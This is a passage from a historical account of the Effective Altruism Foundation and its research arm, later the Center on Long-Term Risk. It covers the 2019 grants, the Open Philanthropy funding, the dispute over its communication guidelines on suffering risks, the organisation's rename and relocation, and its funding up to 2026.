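| 2019 | Miles Tidmarsh and three colleagues | $20,000 | Models of cooperation in technology races |
| 2019 | Jaime Sevilla | $12,147 | A model of when actions are time-sensitive |
| 2019 | Riley Harris | $5,000 | Summer schools and conferences, to explore an economics PhD |

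The 2019 grants totaled $221,306. The EAF Fund had advertised about $800,000 for that round, and in mid-December it still had $600,000. EAF blamed this partly on its failure to hire an analyst for the fund.

The fund also seems to have lacked suitable applicants. The managers approved the grant for wild-animal research partly because they had so much money, although they did not think the research served the fund's main priorities. They doubted that Sevilla's project would produce significant new insights, and might have rejected it if his draft paper on another subject had not impressed them. They gave Tidmarsh's team a smaller grant than the $75,000 it had asked for, as an investment in its members' careers.

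Almost half of the 2019 money went to recipients with ties to EAF. Pulver was a former employee who had worked with two of the three managers, and the Wild Animal Initiative was partly a former EAF project. The managers disclosed both connections and said they had carefully considered the conflict of interest in Pulver's case. They could hardly have avoided knowing some of the applicants in such a small field, but these ties make the grants weaker evidence that the research was attracting newcomers.

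### How good was the research?

At the end of 2018, EAF admitted that it had not given enough priority to organising its internal research and publishing an agenda. A year later, it was satisfied with its internal drafts and had shared nine of them with workshop participants, but it had missed its goals for written output. It also lacked a lead researcher with academic experience and management skills. An organisation that asks for donations has little reason to exaggerate its failures, so these admissions are probably accurate.

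When a reader asked in 2018 for evidence that the research was useful, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) replied that the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, had quoted several of its publications in its own research agenda. EAF also said that Max Daniel's talk on s-risks had been well received and that researchers at similar organisations had commented positively. Others had told EAF that its writing was often too long and broad, and could seem absurd to readers.

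FRI's work also drew some outside interest. The Future of Life Institute interviewed Sotala about his paper with Gloor in the podcast episode *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*. Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser consulted Tomasik in 2016 for an investigation into which beings are conscious. This is evidence that people in the same field knew FRI's work and found it worth discussing. It is much weaker evidence that the work made s-risks less likely, which would be hard to show for any research of this kind.

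Mike Johnson made a more basic objection in July 2017, when, according to Timelines, he argued against FRI's view of consciousness, type-A materialism. Type-A materialists think that once science has explained everything a brain does, there is nothing left to explain about consciousness. If they are right, there may be no exact answer to the question of which machines can suffer. That would be a problem for FRI, which wanted to prevent suffering in machines.

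FRI's own publications contain a partial reply. Sotala and Gloor, whose paper reached the journal the month after Johnson's post, called the requirements for consciousness and suffering "a major question mark". They allowed that only minds with a particular kind of self-model might be able to suffer, which would make suffering programs less common, and they recommended more research on the biology and algorithms of suffering. This answers the charge that their case depended on a single theory, but it leaves the size of the risk very uncertain.

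The objection is weaker against the work on threats and war, which anyone would want to prevent. But EAF confirmed to a reader of its 2019 review that the s-risks it had in mind would mostly involve artificial minds. So its reasons for ranking this work above other causes still depended on whether such minds could suffer.

### What continues today

Of the ideas the money helped develop, surrogate goals have lasted best. Safe Pareto improvements, a related idea, are the subject of one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) two main research agendas in 2026, and CLR's *Research Overview* credits Clifton's agenda with a continuing influence on that work. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* came out in November 2026.

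The other current agenda, which is newer, concerns "model personas", the characters that language models take on. In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk was studying how undesirable personas emerge.

Oesterheld's idea of cooperation with distant beings, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, was still one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) research programmes in 2022. CLR's *Overview* of the subject now says it is not a current priority, although the CLR Fund made a £1,200 grant in March 2026 for research on related interactions between AI systems.

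The fund may have had a lasting effect through the people it supported. In 2020 and 2021 it gave Anthony DiGiovanni, then a PhD student in Michigan, $83,343 to do research instead of teaching. He has since written CLR's plans for its 2027 work on safe Pareto improvements.

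## What changed in 2019 and 2020, when a large funder arrived and FRI was renamed?

Open Philanthropy gave EAF $1 million over two years. At $500,000 a year, the grant covered about half of EAF's 2020 budget. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, dates the award to July 2019. Over the next eight months, EAF moved its headquarters to London and replaced its own brand and FRI's with a single new one.

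### Why Open Philanthropy gave the money

Open Philanthropy shared EAF's concern about suffering, but had "felt ambivalent" about its new grantee's work until then because it thought such speculative work could do more harm than good unless EAF communicated carefully about it. It was wholly positive about some of the projects, but did not name them.

A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to approach longtermism "with greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems". FRI's research on preventing wars between AI systems fits that description. Open Philanthropy classed the grant as support for the effective altruism community and made it partly to influence how EAF worked, so the grant is only weak evidence that Open Philanthropy thought highly of FRI's research.

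The money made EAF less dependent on its few large private donors, but EAF now also had to worry about what would happen after the two years.

### Two sets of guidelines

EAF had begun working on its communication before the grant. In March 2019, it wrote guidelines for people who write about suffering in the long-term future. The version that later became public, *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019), dates from 10 September. Jonas Vollmer and Stefan Torges were EAF's co-executive directors.

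EAF was worried that someone might conclude from its ideas that human extinction would be a good thing, and try to bring it about. It thought people were most likely to do something harmful if they held three beliefs together:

- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- People should always do what seems best by their own values, even if common sense and almost everyone else are against it.
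- People should take their ideas literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

EAF already argued against acting unilaterally, and it saw taking ideas seriously as a core part of effective altruism. So it decided to do less to promote pessimism about the future. The guidelines were a precaution, and EAF knew of no case of violence.

EAF made four requests of authors:

- Avoid leading readers to contemplate causing extinction. It is usually better to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks than about how bad the future could be overall. Authors can share riskier material privately.
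- Include some of the best arguments against suffering-focused views, going "beyond academic norms" if necessary.
- Promote cooperation and compromise, and consider acknowledging that preventing extinction is another way to improve the future.
- Use vivid descriptions of suffering only where they are essential, and put them in context.

These requests covered everything from social media posts to scholarly publications. If authors could not be both cooperative and honest, EAF wanted them to choose honesty.

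Vollmer and colleagues also expected EAF to benefit from joint retreats with leading AI alignment researchers, better access to large donors and talented people, and advice from senior researchers. They feared that an attack by someone associated with their ideas would shut them out of AI safety work and make it much harder to recruit and raise money.

Nick Beckstead, who was Open Philanthropy's programme officer for effective altruism and one of the two people who investigated the grant, wrote the other set of guidelines. According to EAF, he wrote it in response to EAF's guidelines. In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked longtermists who mainly wanted to prevent extinction to acknowledge that the future could contain terrible suffering even if humanity survived, and not to give the impression that longtermism was only about extinction. He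 also asked them to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average.

Beckstead put one request in bold because it was especially important to EAF. He wanted authors to mention ways of reducing astronomical suffering if they were comfortable doing so, had a receptive audience and followed EAF's guidelines. Like EAF, he put truth ahead of cooperation. He did not want anyone to cite work they thought did not deserve it or to exaggerate how plausible they found an idea.

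Five organisations endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, including Open Philanthropy and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. So did Carl Shulman and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. The endorsements were valuable to EAF because the endorsers reached far more readers than FRI did.

### The dispute

Both sets of guidelines were private until Simon Knutsson (2019) criticised them in a long essay on 16 October. Knutsson was a philosophy PhD student in Stockholm and a former FRI researcher. Torges had shared the guidelines with him on 18 July. Knutsson had objected, and on 29 July he had asked FRI to remove him from its website.

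His main complaint was that a funder and its grantee were privately trying to influence which moral views people defended in public. He quoted a message in which Torges wrote that EAF would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". Torges expected the trade to be good overall, because EAF had already been able to comment on important material from 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. Beckstead had also invited people to EAF's research retreat in May. If this was the California workshop that researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI attended, some of them may have come because Beckstead invited them rather than because of FRI's reputation.

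Knutsson described several cases in which he thought EAF had gone too far:

- Torges asked him whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted. In the paper, "The World Destruction Argument", Knutsson challenged the moral views of people like Beckstead. Critics of negative utilitarianism, which aims only to minimise suffering, often object that it would justify killing everyone. Knutsson argued that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it could justify killing everyone to replace them with happier beings. He refused to make changes, and Torges dropped the matter.
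- Vollmer told him that he might have discouraged someone from posting about the paper on a forum if the post had used a "world destruction" framing.
- Torges contacted a philosophy professor who was giving a seminar on whether extinction would be good overall. Knutsson did not know what Torges had said.

None of this stopped anyone from publishing. Suggesting a new title is normal among colleagues, but the suggestion carries more weight when it comes from someone whose organisation can fund the author. Knutsson wrote that EAF had essentially told him he could probably get funding in future if he followed the guidelines. He understood them to bind anyone EAF employed or funded.

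Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation. If it were, he argued, the same people should be just as worried about traditional utilitarianism. This is a fair challenge to the guidelines' focus on pessimism, but it does not show the worry was insincere. Someone could reasonably think that readers are more likely to act on "the future will be terrible" than on "we should replace humanity with happier beings", which nobody can currently do. Beckstead also warned his own side against naive consequentialism and acting unilaterally.

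Most commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum disliked the essay. In the thread *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, one wrote that guidelines against encouraging people to end the world "seem very reasonable", and criticised Knutsson for not verifying his claims or giving the people he accused a chance to reply. Another thought a shorter, better-researched piece on the same themes could have been valuable. Much of the thread was about other accusations in the essay, unrelated to EAF.

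In December 2019, EAF decided to publish its guidelines. A commenter on its annual review then made a more precise objection, arguing that other longtermists give up little by mentioning astronomical suffering, because nearly everyone already thinks it would be bad. But EAF was asking suffering-focused authors to present arguments against their own moral views. The commenter called this "a bit asymmetric as a trade" and suggested that it might be best to have two organisations, one for s-risks and another for promoting suffering-focused ethics.

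Vollmer answered that both documents recommended mentioning moral uncertainty and the other side's important arguments. He also thought balanced writing would be more convincing to effective altruists. EAF had asked community members for feedback, which was largely positive, and would reconsider the guidelines after a year. The commenter accepted that the arrangement might be fair, but still thought the two sides were making different kinds of concession.

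The texts support the commenter on this point. Beckstead made a real concession by asking authors to be open about their moral assumptions, but he did not ask them to include the best arguments against their views, or to avoid discussing those views in favour of more practical topics. EAF gave up more in what its authors could comfortably write, and in return its concerns were mentioned in much more widely read work. Whether that exchange was worthwhile depends on whether one cares more about reducing s-risks or about spreading suffering-focused ethics.

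The Effective Altruism Foundation conceded that it had not sought feedback systematically enough and should have published the full guidelines sooner.

### Did the grant depend on the guidelines?

In its review of 2019, EAF wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. Beckstead was involved in both the guidelines and the grant. EAF said it had worked with him on the guidelines, and in its September text it credits him with a list of examples of what does and does not count as unacceptable violence. The two documents' passages on violence are nearly identical.

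There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a formal condition of its grant. Knutsson wrote that he gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF had not written them. This is his interpretation of a private conversation, and the manager's remark could have been based on anything from an explicit demand to a guess about what had impressed the funder.

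Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether it had explicitly or implicitly made the grant conditional on the guidelines, and it replied that it had nothing to add to its grant page. In a separate post on 12 November, Knutsson (2019) summarised his exchange with Torges, who first said he could not share more information and then said EAF was not interested in discussing the issue with Knutsson. These refusals do not show that the grant was conditional, but they left the question open when either organisation could have answered it.

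The dates are also inconclusive. EAF wrote the first version about four months before the award, when the two organisations may already have been discussing a grant. The September text is a poor guide to what Open Philanthropy saw before it decided. Knutsson thought EAF had softened the language after he complained, and EAF would not give him the July version.

EAF had its own reasons for the change. It had spent about four years trying to improve relations with longtermists who focused on extinction, and had already shifted from public moral advocacy towards research in response to their feedback. Whether or not anyone required the guidelines, they most likely made the grant easier to get, and EAF had a strong incentive to keep a funder happy when that funder was providing half the budget.

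The arrangement outlasted the original grant period. EAF had planned to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020 but postponed this. The renamed organisation, the Center on Long-Term Risk, reported in *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* that it had extended its "commitment" to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022 after talking to Open Philanthropy's staff. It admitted that it had not been able to spend as much time on the reassessment as it wanted.

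### London and a new name

EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to Primrose Hill in London in late 2019, with a team of six. It hoped to attract and keep staff more easily and to work with researchers in London and Oxford. That year it had also published a report on unusually innovative research groups, and concluded from it that the organization needed stronger research leadership and that its researchers should work closer together.

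Some people thought EAF had not considered the change carefully. EAF blamed this impression on its own poor communication. It also admitted that it had not realised how much the new focus on s-risks would change its employees' daily work.

Jesse Clifton, the research agenda's main author, filled the leadership gap. EAF had hoped he would become lead researcher in mid-2020, but by March it was already calling him its research director. He later became executive director and stepped down in January 2025, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*.

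On 6 March 2020, EAF renamed FRI the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and announced that it would stop using its own brand. The Center on Long-Term Risk gave several reasons:

- "Foundational Research Institute" sounded grandiose and confusing for such a small group. Outsiders had said so too.
- The word "institute" is protected in the UK. It also suggested that the group mainly wrote academic papers, although it made grants, ran workshops and gave career advice as well.
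- EAF had chosen its name to coordinate effective altruists in German-speaking countries, which it no longer did. In Britain, people could easily confuse it with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The team started with more than 600 ideas for a new name. It decided to leave "suffering" out of the name and put it in the tagline and mission statement, because academics tended to associate the word with activism or direct charity. The choice fits the guidelines' emphasis on practical risks over moral views, but EAF did not mention the guidelines as a reason.

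The renaming brought EAF's and FRI's work on s-risks together under one brand but did not create a new legal entity. EAF kept its name for its existing legal entities to save effort, so anyone who donated to CLR in 2020 was still legally donating to EAF.

CLR then grew quickly. It hired six people for its research team in 2020, and its 2021 budget was $1.83 million for 13.7 full-time equivalents, almost twice EAF's 2020 budget. Vollmer left in June 2020, and CLR tried out a new director. By October its reserves had fallen to $950,000, enough for about six and a half months of planned spending, according to CLR.

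Another funder soon became more important than Open Philanthropy. The Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a new non-profit, gave CLR about $1.24 million in 2021, which was more than Open Philanthropy's grant had provided over two years. CLR's staff also advised CERR on which projects to fund. At the end of the year, CLR warned that it might have serious difficulty continuing at the same level without CERR's support.

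The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) estimated its net assets in December 2021 at CHF 2.07 million, enough to last almost nine months, but noted that CERR and another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had yet to pay about CHF 1.47 million of this. Without that money, CLR had enough for about two and a half months.

### Independence from EAF

CLR registered as a charity in England and Wales on 7 July 2021, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*. CLR dates the transfer of its operations to the end of that year, but it was still finalising the move in early 2022. CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) therefore gives the date as 2021–22.

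The new charity had its own constitution and board but shared many people with EAF. Three of its five trustees in 2024 (Vollmer, Max Daniel and Tobias Baumann) had been on EAF's board in 2017, and Torges was a fourth trustee. OpenCharities' directory entry *Center On Long-Term Risk* still lists "Effective Altruism Foundation" as another name for CLR.

EAF continued to help CLR after the separation by collecting donations for it, as did its sister organisations in Germany and the United States. CLR advised them on grants but never funded them. In 2024, EAF made four grants totalling £9,724 on CLR's recommendation.

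That year EAF's Swiss foundation decided to close and transferred restricted and unrestricted donations to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). The foundation went into liquidation that December, with David Althaus as president. EAF named Daniel Kestenholz, who had worked in CLR's operations team until 2020, as liquidator. CLR says that EAF ceased operations in 2025.

CLR names four institutional funders as of October 2026:

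- Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit that was called Polaris Ventures until early 2025. It appears to be CERR's successor, since CLR has also received money from it and advised it on grants.
- Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund.
- Community Foundation Ireland.

CLR also has individual donors, but they provide a much smaller share of its income than in FRI's early years. In 2024, grants made up 92% of the £2.27 million CLR received in donations and grants, although the grants may include money that EAF passed on as it closed.
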